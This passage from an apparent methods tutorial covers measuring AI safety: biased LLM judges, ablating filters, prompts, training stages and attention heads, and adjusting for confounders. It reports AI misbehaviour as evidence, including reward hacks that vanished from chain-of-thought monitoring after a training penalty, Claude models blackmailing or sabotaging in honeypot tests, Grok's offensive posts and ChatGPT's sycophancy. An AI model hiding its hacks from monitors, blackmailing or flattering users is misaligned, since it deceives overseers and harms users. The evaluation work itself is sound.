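*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured how much a safety result depended on the judge. The tested prompt told a model to list the evidence present and missing, decide whether it was sufficient, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it was not. The outcome was "unsafe overconfidence", which meant giving a definitive medical answer based on insufficient or contradictory information without stating the uncertainty or asking for what was missing.

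Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 each answered 300 medical items twice, once with a standard prompt and once with the evidence prompt. Many of the items had relevant details removed. According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, 49.3% of the standard answers showed unsafe overconfidence, compared with 24.7% of the answers to the evidence prompt. Only the standard answer was unsafe in 348 of the 1,200 pairs, and only the answer to the evidence prompt was unsafe in 52.

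A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same pairs and found a reduction of 13.1 points, about half as large. Of the 3,534 responses that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 that Sonnet rated safe, while Sonnet flagged only 15 that GPT-5.4-nano rated safe. The gap between the judges' unsafe rates also depended on the model being judged; it was 54 points for Gemini but less than 5 for Grok. In a side experiment with contradictory evidence, the prompt seemed to make Gemini worse according to one judge and better according to the other.

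Physicians who didn't know the prompt, the model or the judges' labels then reviewed some of the responses. In a set of 72, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones. In a separate set of disputed responses, the two physicians whose ratings Afrasyab considered reliable agreed with Sonnet's labels in all 46 cases they could assess.

These figures suggest differential error, though they don't prove it. If the false-positive rate had been 45% under both prompts, the judge would have flagged at least 45% of the answers to the evidence prompt, because its sensitivity was higher than that, but it flagged only 24.7%. One explanation is that the 72 responses were unusual, since Afrasyab chose them to include more unsafe answers, partly by using a prompt that forced the model to commit. The other is that the judge's false-positive rate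 was lower under the evidence prompt, which would exaggerate the gain.

A further set of 120 responses, balanced across models and prompts, supports the same conclusion. The physicians labeled 6.7% of them unsafe, while the judge labeled 44% unsafe. If half came from each prompt and the set was representative, the true unsafe rate under the standard prompt could be at most about 13%, so a true reduction of 24.7 points would be impossible. This bound is rough because it depends on about eight unsafe responses.

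Afrasyab also tested whether the judge was simply rewarding the evidence prompt's section headings. Two control arms used the same headings on a subset of the items. The neutral version did not tell the model to abstain or to commit to an answer, while the format version told it to commit to a definitive answer.

| Prompt | Unsafe overconfidence, main judge |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Neutral, same headings | 37.7% |
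| Evidence prompt | 22.9% |
| Format, same headings and a definitive answer | 79.8% |

The headings alone can't explain the result, because responses with identical headings ranged from 23% to 80% unsafe. The structure accounted for 9.0 points of the 23.8-point reduction, and the instruction to abstain accounted for the other 14.8. But the same judge scored every arm, and only the evidence prompt contained an explicit instruction to be cautious. If the judge was too lenient towards cautious wording, that could have produced part of the 14.8 points, and Afrasyab acknowledges that such a bias could distort the split.

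The outcome also counted declining to diagnose as safe even when the case contained enough information, a flaw that a perfect judge would not fix. On 330 pairs of answers to complete cases, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude, and 10 for Grok, but it fell from 75% to 17% for Gemini. A third model scored these answers against the recorded diagnoses, and no physician checked its scores. Gemini's drop is too large for moderate scoring errors to explain, and a developer who looked only at the safety outcome would have missed it.

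### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only as long as the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

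The two results have different denominators. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the 61% as a relative fall in how often hacking-related terms appeared. The 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all reward hacks, meaning shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Meanwhile, characteristics of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common.

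Suppose that the number of hacks rose in line with those characteristics, from 100 to 126:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |

The number of hacks mentioned would then have fallen by about 10%, not 61%. A 61% drop in the number of openly discussed hacks would require hacking as a whole to have fallen by almost half, which would contradict the evidence from the solutions. The model might instead have used fewer such terms each time it mentioned a hack.

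The reasoning became a less sensitive measure of hacking. A monitor that flagged every hack mentioned in the reasoning, and nothing else, would have caught 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. Under the assumption in the table, it would have shown a 10% improvement while hacking rose by 26%. A count of hacking-related terms would have shown an apparent improvement of 61%.

These figures compare the start and end of one small run, which was not part of any production model, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty. During the run, the model also got better at the tasks and may have discovered new hacks or changed how much it wrote. Google offers some evidence against these alternative explanations, since mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning. The penalty is therefore a plausible cause of the fall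 in mentions, but Google did not randomly assign it across several runs, and two runs are too few to estimate how much the result would vary between runs with the same settings.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an accident that affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and counts it as at least the second such accident at Anthropic.

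Ordinary changes to training might also make reasoning less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Models that predicted text better in pretraining were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) could increase models' control over their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how much a monitor would miss, but the results are a reason to doubt that a reasoning monitor is equally sensitive for two models trained differently.

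### Human labels in both arms

The observed rates of 10.8% and 7.8% in the invented experiment are compatible with a real improvement, no change or an increase in harm, depending on the judge's error rates in each arm. Frauen and colleagues point out that researchers cannot identify the true effect from a biased judge's scores without unbiased human labels.

If human labels reveal the error rates, an analyst can rearrange the earlier formula to recover the true rate:

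```
p = (observed rate − FPR) / (Se − FPR)
```

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With each arm's own error rates, it gives 10% for both arms of the invented experiment. If the developer saves money by estimating the error rates only in the control arm and using them for both, the treated arm's estimate becomes (7.8 − 2) / 0.88 = 6.6%. The correction then increases the false gain from 3 points to 3.4.

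*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the bias from sharing error rates in this way is proportional to 1/J, so it is larger when the judge is weaker. In a test on biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Sharing error rates between the models produced a confident estimate that ranked their accuracy in the wrong order.

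Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating sensitivity altogether. Humans label a random subsample of the responses in each arm, and the analyst uses their labels to measure the judge's average error there:

```
estimated harm rate in an arm
    = average judge label, all responses
    + average of (human label − judge label), labelled responses
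```

Suppose humans label 500 of the 5,000 responses in each arm of the invented experiment, and the labelled responses happen to match the true proportions exactly.

| Labelled responses | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, according to humans | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged by the judge | 54 | 39 |
| Correction | −0.8 points | +2.2 points |
| Corrected harm rate | 10.8 − 0.8 = 10% | 7.8 + 2.2 = 10% |

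The correction removes the false gain but widens the 95% interval for the difference from ±1.1 points to about ±2.7, because it relies on only 500 human-labeled responses per arm. Using the human labels alone would give ±3.7, so the judge still adds useful information. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the corrected estimate is unbiased even though the judge is biased, and that more judged examples reduce its variance without adding bias.

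A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. In comparisons of language models, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that in some cases uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful, while PPI++ intervals were moderately wide and contained the true value.

The subsample must be random within each arm. Labels from the control arm alone would not reveal the drop in sensitivity, nor would labels collected before the developer introduced the component. Afrasyab's disputed responses can help show which judge is right, but their average error would not be a valid correction because he selected them for the judges' disagreement. Humans may label some kinds of response more often than others, which helps when harm is rare, if the analyst knows each response's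 probability of selection and weights the labels accordingly. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels, but at a harm rate of 10%, a random sample of 15 would typically include only one or two harmful responses.

The method also requires the human labels to be right on average in each arm. If warnings and polite qualifications mislead the human raters as well as the judge, the correction does not remove that shared error. Hiding the arm from the raters keeps them from being biased by knowing which prompt produced a response, but the response's style can still affect them. For reward hacking, raters who read only the reasoning would miss the same silent hacks as the monitor, so they need to examine the solution.

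## Ablation: what removing a component shows

Even when researchers measure harm accurately, comparing an old system with a new one doesn't show which part of the new system made it safer. Developers often investigate this by ablation, which means removing or neutralising one component and measuring how behaviour changes. The estimand is the effect of removal with everything else left in place:

```
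effect of removing c = E[Y(system without c)] − E[Y(whole system)]
```

If Y = 1 for a harmful reply, a positive result means that harm rises when component c is gone. "Everything else" covers different things for different components:

| Ablation | What stays the same | What responds to the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off a filter or prompt | The model's weights and the user's first message | The reply and the rest of the conversation |
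| Retraining without a stage | The data and settings of the other stages | The weights that every later stage starts from |
| Neutralising an internal part | The weights, the input and all earlier computation | All later computation in the same run |

A component that can be switched on or off is the simplest to test, because a service can randomise its setting for each conversation. Retraining without a particular stage measures that stage's effect within the training recipe, so the experimental unit is the training run. Removing an internal part of the network requires a replacement value, because the rest of the network uses that part's output, and the choice of value can change the result a great deal.

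### Two safeguards that cover for each other

Suppose the invented chat service has an output filter, A, and a safety prompt, B, and tests all four combinations on a set of difficult requests. These are the invented harm rates:

| | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 40% | 5% |
| A on | 4% | 3% |

Removing A from the full system raises harm from 3% to 5%, and removing B instead raises it to 4%. Removing both raises it to 40%, because each safeguard stops most of the harm that the other would have stopped. Removing them one at a time therefore understates how much they matter together. Once the service has dropped A, dropping B raises harm by 35 points instead of 1.

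The interaction measures how far the two effects depart from simple addition:

```
interaction = both − A only − B only + neither
            = 3 − 4 − 5 + 40
            = 34 points
```

The interaction also equals the increase in harm from removing both safeguards minus the increases from removing each one separately, 37 − 2 − 1 = 34 points. Much of it is unavoidable, because A alone removes 36 points and B alone removes 35, and together they can't remove 71 points from a rate of 40%. If the safeguards failed independently, A would let through a tenth of harmful replies and B an eighth of those, leaving a harm rate of 0.5% and an interaction of 31.5 points. The other 2.5 points arise because the two safeguards miss many of the same replies, which keeps the harm rate at 3%.

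A developer who wants to divide the 37 points between A and B can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It averages what a component contributes over every order of adding the components:

```
A:  ½ × [(40 − 4) + (5 − 3)]  =  ½ × (36 + 2)  =  19 points
B:  ½ × [(40 − 5) + (4 − 3)]  =  ½ × (35 + 1)  =  18 points
```

Järviniemi and colleagues used the same averaging to split their regression's fit between strategic and non-strategic factors. The shares add up to the total, so they are convenient for assigning credit. They are poor forecasts of what adding or removing a component will do. A's share is 19 points, but removing A from the full system raises harm by 2 points, and adding it to an unprotected system lowers harm by 36.

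Measuring an interaction requires a factorial design, in which the experimenter runs every combination of components. This is easy for components that can be switched on or off in each conversation, since the service can randomize each one independently. However, the number of combinations doubles with each added component, so ten components have 1,024, whereas removing them one at a time takes only 11 versions of the system. Removing every pair as well brings the total to 56, but three safeguards would still look unimportant if any one of them could do the job of the other two.

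Redundancy also makes the effect of removing a single component hard to detect. With 1,000 conversations per arm, the 95% interval around the 1-point increase in harm from removing B runs from about −0.6 to 2.6 points. The analyst would probably report no significant effect for B, even though that prompt on its own cuts harm from 40% to 5%.

*MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for systems of several AI agents, combines a local guard on each agent's inputs and tool calls with two kinds of system-wide check, one deterministic and one semantic. On one benchmark, every version that includes the local guard lets through 0.0% of attacks, so removing the system-wide checks doesn't change that rate. This result can't show whether the checks would stop any of these attacks on their own. Running a check alone is more informative, and in one run with only the semantic check, the attack succeeded.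 On a different benchmark, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time against the local guard alone and 36.6% against the semantic check alone.

### Removing lines from a prompt

Redundancy can hide a harmful component as easily as a protective one. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on X for some hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the team blamed a code update that had brought back deprecated instructions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the team said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the behaviour to three lines, including one telling the chatbot not to fear offending people. If each of those lines had been enough on its own to cause the behaviour, removing them one at a time would have changed nothing, and all three would have looked harmless. A search for harmful lines therefore also needs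 to remove lines together, or add them one at a time to a clean prompt.

Sometimes a line in a prompt does harm only in combination with others. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction to keep replies short, which the company added to its coding tool's system prompt in April 2026 after weeks of tests had shown no regressions. When users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the line in an otherwise bare prompt might not have revealed the problem.

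OpenAI similarly said in an early assessment that several changes in its April 2025 update, which had each looked beneficial individually, may have combined to make ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. Testing each change against the old model measures its effect when added first. As the four-cell example shows, those measurements can reveal little about the combined effect of all the changes.

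### Retraining without a stage

A factorial test of training stages takes a lot of compute, because every combination needs at least one training run. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports narrower comparisons from Anthropic. The main outcome was how often a Claude model misbehaved in honeypots, fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

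One of their datasets, "difficult advice", consists of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. A six-step pipeline produced it, with Claude drafting and rewriting the prompts and responses. The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Misbehaviour |
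|---|---|---|
| Adding about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in honeypots | Starting model (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% → 15% |
| Writing such examples under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning | Starting model, type of dilemma, filter for good behaviour | 15% → 3% |
| Removing prompt rewriting from the advice pipeline | The other five steps | about 1% → 2% |
| Removing response rewriting from the advice pipeline | The other five steps | about 1% → 19% |
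| Adding constitution documents and stories | Later chat training | 65% → 19% (blackmail only) |
| Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning | The users' messages | Faster improvement |

The fall from 22% to 15% is measured against the untouched model, so it includes any effect of further training in itself. The fall from 15% to 3% comes from a better-controlled comparison, because both arms trained on honeypots in which the model behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues also repeated some of these measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so dataset size is an unlikely explanation.

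A baseline trained on the same amount of unrelated text would separate the effect of the documents' and stories' content from the effect of extra training. In an early test of stories alone, the baseline skipped the document stage instead. The reinforcement learning comparison changed tool definitions and system prompts together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from each.

Kutasov and colleagues credit response rewriting with a nineteen-fold reduction, measured with the other five steps in place. Removing prompt rewriting made no clear difference, since 2% was within the error bars. But response rewriting may make up for weaker prompts, and testing this would require removing both steps together.

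The post doesn't give the number of training runs per arm. If each arm had only one, the results describe those particular models, and the random seed could account for part of each gap. The largest difference Fraser and colleagues found between two seeds was 9 points, though in smaller models and on a different test. Variation of that size could explain the fall from 22% to 15%, but not easily the 18-point worsening when response rewriting was removed.

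A further experiment tested whether the gains would survive reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model:

| Version | Constitution documents | Chat training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic |
| 2 | Yes | Generic |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality data on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality data on the model's values |

The researchers then ran the same kind of reinforcement learning on each version. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter companion post, reports that the more aligned versions remained more aligned than the others throughout.

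Comparing versions 1 and 2 isolates the effect of the documents, and comparing version 2 with 3 or 4 isolates the effect of the chat data. No version has the better chat data without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the two are redundant. It can show how the documents interact with reinforcement learning, because versions 1 and 2, before and after that stage, cover all four combinations. Kutasov and colleagues describe this interaction as positive.

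### Replacing the activity of an internal part

Researchers also ablate parts of the network itself, such as a single neuron or an attention head, a unit that moves information between positions in the text. Li and Janson (2024) describe the usual methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces the part's value with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the part's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the part's value on another input chosen at random. In all three, the replacement carries no information about the current input.

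Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage performance. Deletion removes information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, or give later layers a combination of values that did not occur in training. Researchers who want to know what a part contributes usually want to measure only the effect of deletion.

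Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. They reason that any additional damage from another method must be spoofing, because the best constant carries no information about the input either. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. On this task, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other methods therefore came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without the component's information. A developer who plans to delete the component still needs the result for zero ablation.

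The same replacement can even have opposite effects on different inputs. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models that judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each statement with a partner that differs only in the fact asserted, and expressed any replacement as a dose:

```
dose = 2 × (midpoint − replacement) / (partner's value − original value)
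```

The midpoint is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement. Some invented values show how the dose varies:

| Value on the statement | Value on its partner | Replacement | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −6 | 0 (zero) | 0 |
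| 6 | 4 | 0 (zero) | −5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.5 (mean) | −0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 (resampled) | +1 |

Setting the neuron to zero removes the signal in the first row, but the same change pushes the signal far past its opposite in the second. In the last row, the resampled value happens to equal the original, so nothing changes. A study that averages over such cases estimates the effect of a mixture of interventions, much as an analysis of "filter on" may average over several releases of the filter.

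### Self-repair

Redundancy also occurs in networks that nobody designed to be redundant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads across several models and described the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports ablations on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, measured by the margin between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Three attention heads normally supply the right name, but removing all three lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29 because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the three main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing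 the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The small drop of 0.28 correctly estimates what happens when the three heads are removed and the rest of the network responds. But it is a poor measure of how much the heads contribute in the intact model, and ablating each backup on its own is even less informative. Gong and colleagues prove that this can be a failure of identification. In the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant part can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same ablation effect of zero, so no score computed from those measurements can distinguish them, even with more prompts of the same kind.

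To address this, they measure each candidate's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The analyst has to know in advance which main components to remove. In twelve tests of other mechanisms, the ranking's correlation with a separate measure of repair was positive in eleven but weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

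Researchers can insert a part's corrupted value into a clean run, or its clean value into a corrupted run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two results differ by an interaction between the part and the rest of the network. In the chat service, the equivalent figures are the 2 points from removing the filter from the full system and the 36 points from adding it to an unprotected one. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, the two procedures ranked attention heads very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. Interactions can also make a larger ablation less damaging. In GPT-2 small, replacing the values of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 heads known to perform the task lowered it by about 4.7.

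Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later parts always counteract an earlier part, in proportion to its signal, and that ablating the earlier part removes this opposition. In their account, nothing switches on to repair the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one part adds 5 to the margin and a later part subtracts 0.4 times whatever the first part adds. The intact margin is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the first part takes away both terms, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 5. The later part seems to have contributed 2 points of repair, even though it followed the same rule throughout.

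Ahmad and colleagues tested whether apparent repair after ablation comes from dormant backups or from constant opposition by varying the dose on one or two key neurons in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The response of a backup that switched on only after a loss would stay flat and then rise, whereas constant opposition would give a straight line. Of 81 later directions, 68 had reliable slopes, and 52 of those opposed the key neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. The evidence covers true-or-false verdicts at a single answer position, plus seven heads in GPT-2 small, and the responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Constant opposition explains some apparent repair, but these results don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

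### A misplaced hook

Interpreting an ablation assumes that the code removes the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing implementation that didn't. Each layer of GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads, and a projection mixes their outputs before they leave the layer. The faulty code used a hook, which alters values while the model runs, to set one slice of the layer's output to zero, but by then every slice contained contributions from all twelve heads.

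Suppose two heads in a toy layer produce 3 and 1, and the projection outputs their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Removing the first head correctly gives 1 and −1. A hook mistakenly placed after the projection sets the first output to zero instead, which gives 0 and 2, and the 2 still depends on the first head.

Huang compared the faulty and corrected code on a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. Consistency fails here because the faulty code applied a different treatment from the one claimed. Huang's corrected code includes tests that the hook zeroes the requested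 head's values and leaves the other heads' values unchanged.

### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. An ablation can't lower a score of zero, so accuracy on the additions would be the same whether a head mattered or not. On the copying examples, removing a head might make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change even when accuracy stays near 0% or 100%.

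Safety tests have the same problem when models almost never misbehave on them. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on its blackmail test, where an earlier model blackmailed up to 96% of the time, so the test can no longer rank these models. Kutasov and colleagues note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on similar honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. If several components are each enough to keep the score at zero, removing any one of them will show no effect. Using harder test cases, or measuring the probability of a harmful action instead of a yes-or-no count, can make some effects detectable again.

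### Five heads and a thousand random draws

Huang then asked whether the most important heads had larger effects than arbitrary ones. Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to measure those effects again. Without this split, the effects of the chosen heads would be overestimated, because the selection favours heads whose effects are inflated by chance.

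On the new examples, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. As negative controls, Huang tested 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers, for which the average drops were 0.029 and 0.051. No set in either group had as large an effect as the chosen five, which gives p = 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

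Huang also tested whether the heads matter specifically for copying, by subtracting each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random sets, but about 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did (p = 0.078). Huang then did a single larger run with 500 examples per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The advantage over random heads remained, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274.

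In GPT-2 small, the larger run still gives good evidence that the heads affect copying, but it removes the grounds for calling them copying heads. It doesn't prove that they are general-purpose. In DistilGPT2, the specificity test did succeed (p = 0.001). Huang used only zero ablation and one split of the data, so part of the effect could be spoofing. The addition problems are also an awkward comparison, because a model that gets none of them right has no arithmetic ability for an ablation to damage.

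### Adding a direction and removing it

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successfully steering a model, by adding something to its activations, is evidence about how the model normally works. It used a direction that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, which one might interpret as valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state.

The models moved through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carried the model to a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In some runs a message announced the destination three steps ahead, and in matched runs it didn't. The announcement couldn't change the event, but it changed behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, announcing the −15 tile altered about 41% of the actions before the wind, and announcing the +15 tile altered about 24%.

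The researchers first injected the direction into runs without an announcement, at the strength that a real announcement produces. This changed 3.8% of actions, while eight random directions of the same size each changed at most 1%, so the model does respond to the direction. They then removed the direction from runs with an announcement. If the announcement worked through the direction, removing it should have made behaviour after good and bad announcements more similar. The removal changed 8.2% of individual actions, but the difference between good and bad announcements barely fell, from 0.313 to 0.303.

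Injecting the direction shows how it can change the model's behavior, while removing it tests whether a naturally occurring effect depends on it when everything else stays in place. As with the two safeguards, a null result from removal doesn't mean the direction does nothing. Li and colleagues intervened only at the current decision point and in one to three layers, so the model could have recovered the announcement from earlier text or carried it through other layers.

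A model's dependence on a direction can also change with training. Removing the direction at three layers reduced the difference between good and bad announcements by 1.8% in the original model, and the interval included zero. After reinforcement learning on mazes, the reduction was 19.3%, which was larger than the reduction from removing random directions. The comparison uses one training run, so it can't show how often such training would produce this result.

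If adding a vector makes a model behave more safely, a developer can claim that the vector is a working control, but not that the model's ordinary safe behaviour depends on it. Li and colleagues point out that earlier research on directions linked to refusal used both addition and removal to support its causal claim. The two tests together are stronger evidence than either alone, provided that removal affects refusals more than it affects the model's other behaviour.

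## Confounders: stratification and adjustment

In an ablation, the experimenter decides which runs include the component. Analysts often have to work without such an experiment. They may have months of logs from a service that ran its filter mainly on risky conversations, or they may want to compare released models that had a certain kind of safety training with models that didn't. The two groups then differ in other ways too, and the analyst has to adjust for those differences.

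### The backdoor criterion

A backdoor path is a path in a causal graph that connects the treatment to the outcome and starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. In the chat service, with X for the risk level of a conversation, the path is A ← X → Y, as in the earlier confounder graph. Pearl's backdoor criterion defines which sets of variables are enough to adjust for. A set X is sufficient if

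```
1. no variable in X is an effect of A
2. X blocks every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A
```

Holding a confounder fixed blocks the path that runs through it. Condition 1 rules out variables that the treatment changes, such as the number of times a user asks again after a refusal. When both conditions hold, treated and untreated units are exchangeable within each level of X.

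The set doesn't have to include every cause of harm, because blocking each path at one point is enough. Suppose a risk score alone determines how likely the filter is to run:

```
user's intent → wording → risk score → A
user's intent → Y
```

Adjusting for the score blocks the path from A back to the user's intent, even though nobody measured the intent. A filter's rule is code, so the service can log everything the rule uses, whereas a doctor's reasons for prescribing a drug are partly unrecorded. Developers lose this advantage over doctors if staff switch the filter on by hand, if customers can opt out, or if the logs keep only a coarse version of the score.

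### Standardisation

Here is a new set of invented logs from the chat service:

| Risk level | Filtered | Harmful | Unfiltered | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,600 | 160 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Low | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 7,200 | 72 (1%) |
| All | 2,400 | 164 (6.8%) | 7,600 | 152 (2.0%) |

The harm rate is 4.8 points higher with the filter, yet at each risk level the filtered conversations have half the harm rate of the unfiltered ones. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because two thirds of the filtered conversations are high-risk, compared with about 5% of the unfiltered ones.

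The raw and adjusted averages use the same rates but weight them differently:

```
raw:       E[Y | a]  =  Σ E[Y | a, x] P(x | a)
adjusted:  E[Y(a)]   =  Σ E[Y | a, x] P(x)
```

The raw average weights each risk level by its share of the conversations that received treatment a. The adjusted average weights it by its share of all conversations, so both treatments face the same mix. Statisticians call this calculation standardisation, and it follows from the four assumptions set out earlier. High-risk conversations make up 20% of the total, so

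```
filter on:    0.2 × 10%  +  0.8 × 0.5%  =  2.4%
filter off:   0.2 × 20%  +  0.8 × 1%    =  4.8%
```

The filter lowers the harm rate by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 3.3.

Weighting the strata differently gives the average effect for a different group of conversations. Among the conversations that the service filtered, the filter lowered harm by 6.8 points, because most of them were high-risk. Among those it left unfiltered, the filter would have lowered harm by only 1.0 point. The first figure is relevant to deciding whether to remove the filter, and the second to deciding whether to extend it to every conversation.

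### What each method of adjustment adds

Stratification, the method used above, compares treated and untreated units within groups. It breaks down when there are many variables, because twenty yes-or-no variables define about a million groups. The main alternatives cope with more variables, and some of them also change which average the analyst estimates:

| Method | Estimate here | Whose effect it averages |
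|---|---|---|
| Stratification and standardisation | −2.4 points | All conversations |
| Matching each filtered conversation to an unfiltered one | −6.8 points | Filtered conversations |
| Linear regression on filter and risk level | −3.4 points | A mixture of the two risk levels |
| Propensity weighting | −2.4 points | All conversations |
| Double machine learning, simplest form | −3.4 points | The same mixture as the regression |

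Matching pairs each treated unit with a similar untreated one. The comparison is easy to inspect because an analyst can read the two conversations side by side. Here the 1,600 filtered high-risk conversations share 400 matches, so each match counts four times.

Regression fits a formula for the outcome, so it can use data from other groups to make estimates for groups with little data. If the formula allows only one filter effect, large groups with a more even mix of treated and untreated units get the most weight, which is why the estimate is −3.4. Letting the effect differ by risk level and then standardising the predictions brings the estimate back to −2.4.

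Propensity weighting models the treatment instead of the outcome. The propensity score is the probability that a unit receives the treatment, given X. Here it is 0.8 for high-risk conversations and 0.1 for low-risk ones. Each filtered conversation counts as 1 divided by its score, and each unfiltered one as 1 divided by 1 minus its score:

```
filter on:    (160 / 0.8  +  4 / 0.1)  / 10,000  =  2.4%
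filter off:   (80 / 0.2   +  72 / 0.9) / 10,000  =  4.8%
```

Each filtered low-risk conversation is weighted to count as ten, so a few unusual conversations can change the estimate a lot when scores are close to 0 or 1.

A doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of the treatment, and is right with enough data if either model is right. To estimate the harm rate with the filter on, it takes the outcome model's average prediction and adds the weighted average of that model's errors. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 5% harm for every filtered conversation. It expects 80 harmful replies among the 1,600 high-risk ones, where there were 160, and 40 among the 800 low-risk ones, where there were 4:

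```
5%  +  [ (160 − 80) / 0.8  +  (4 − 40) / 0.1 ] / 10,000
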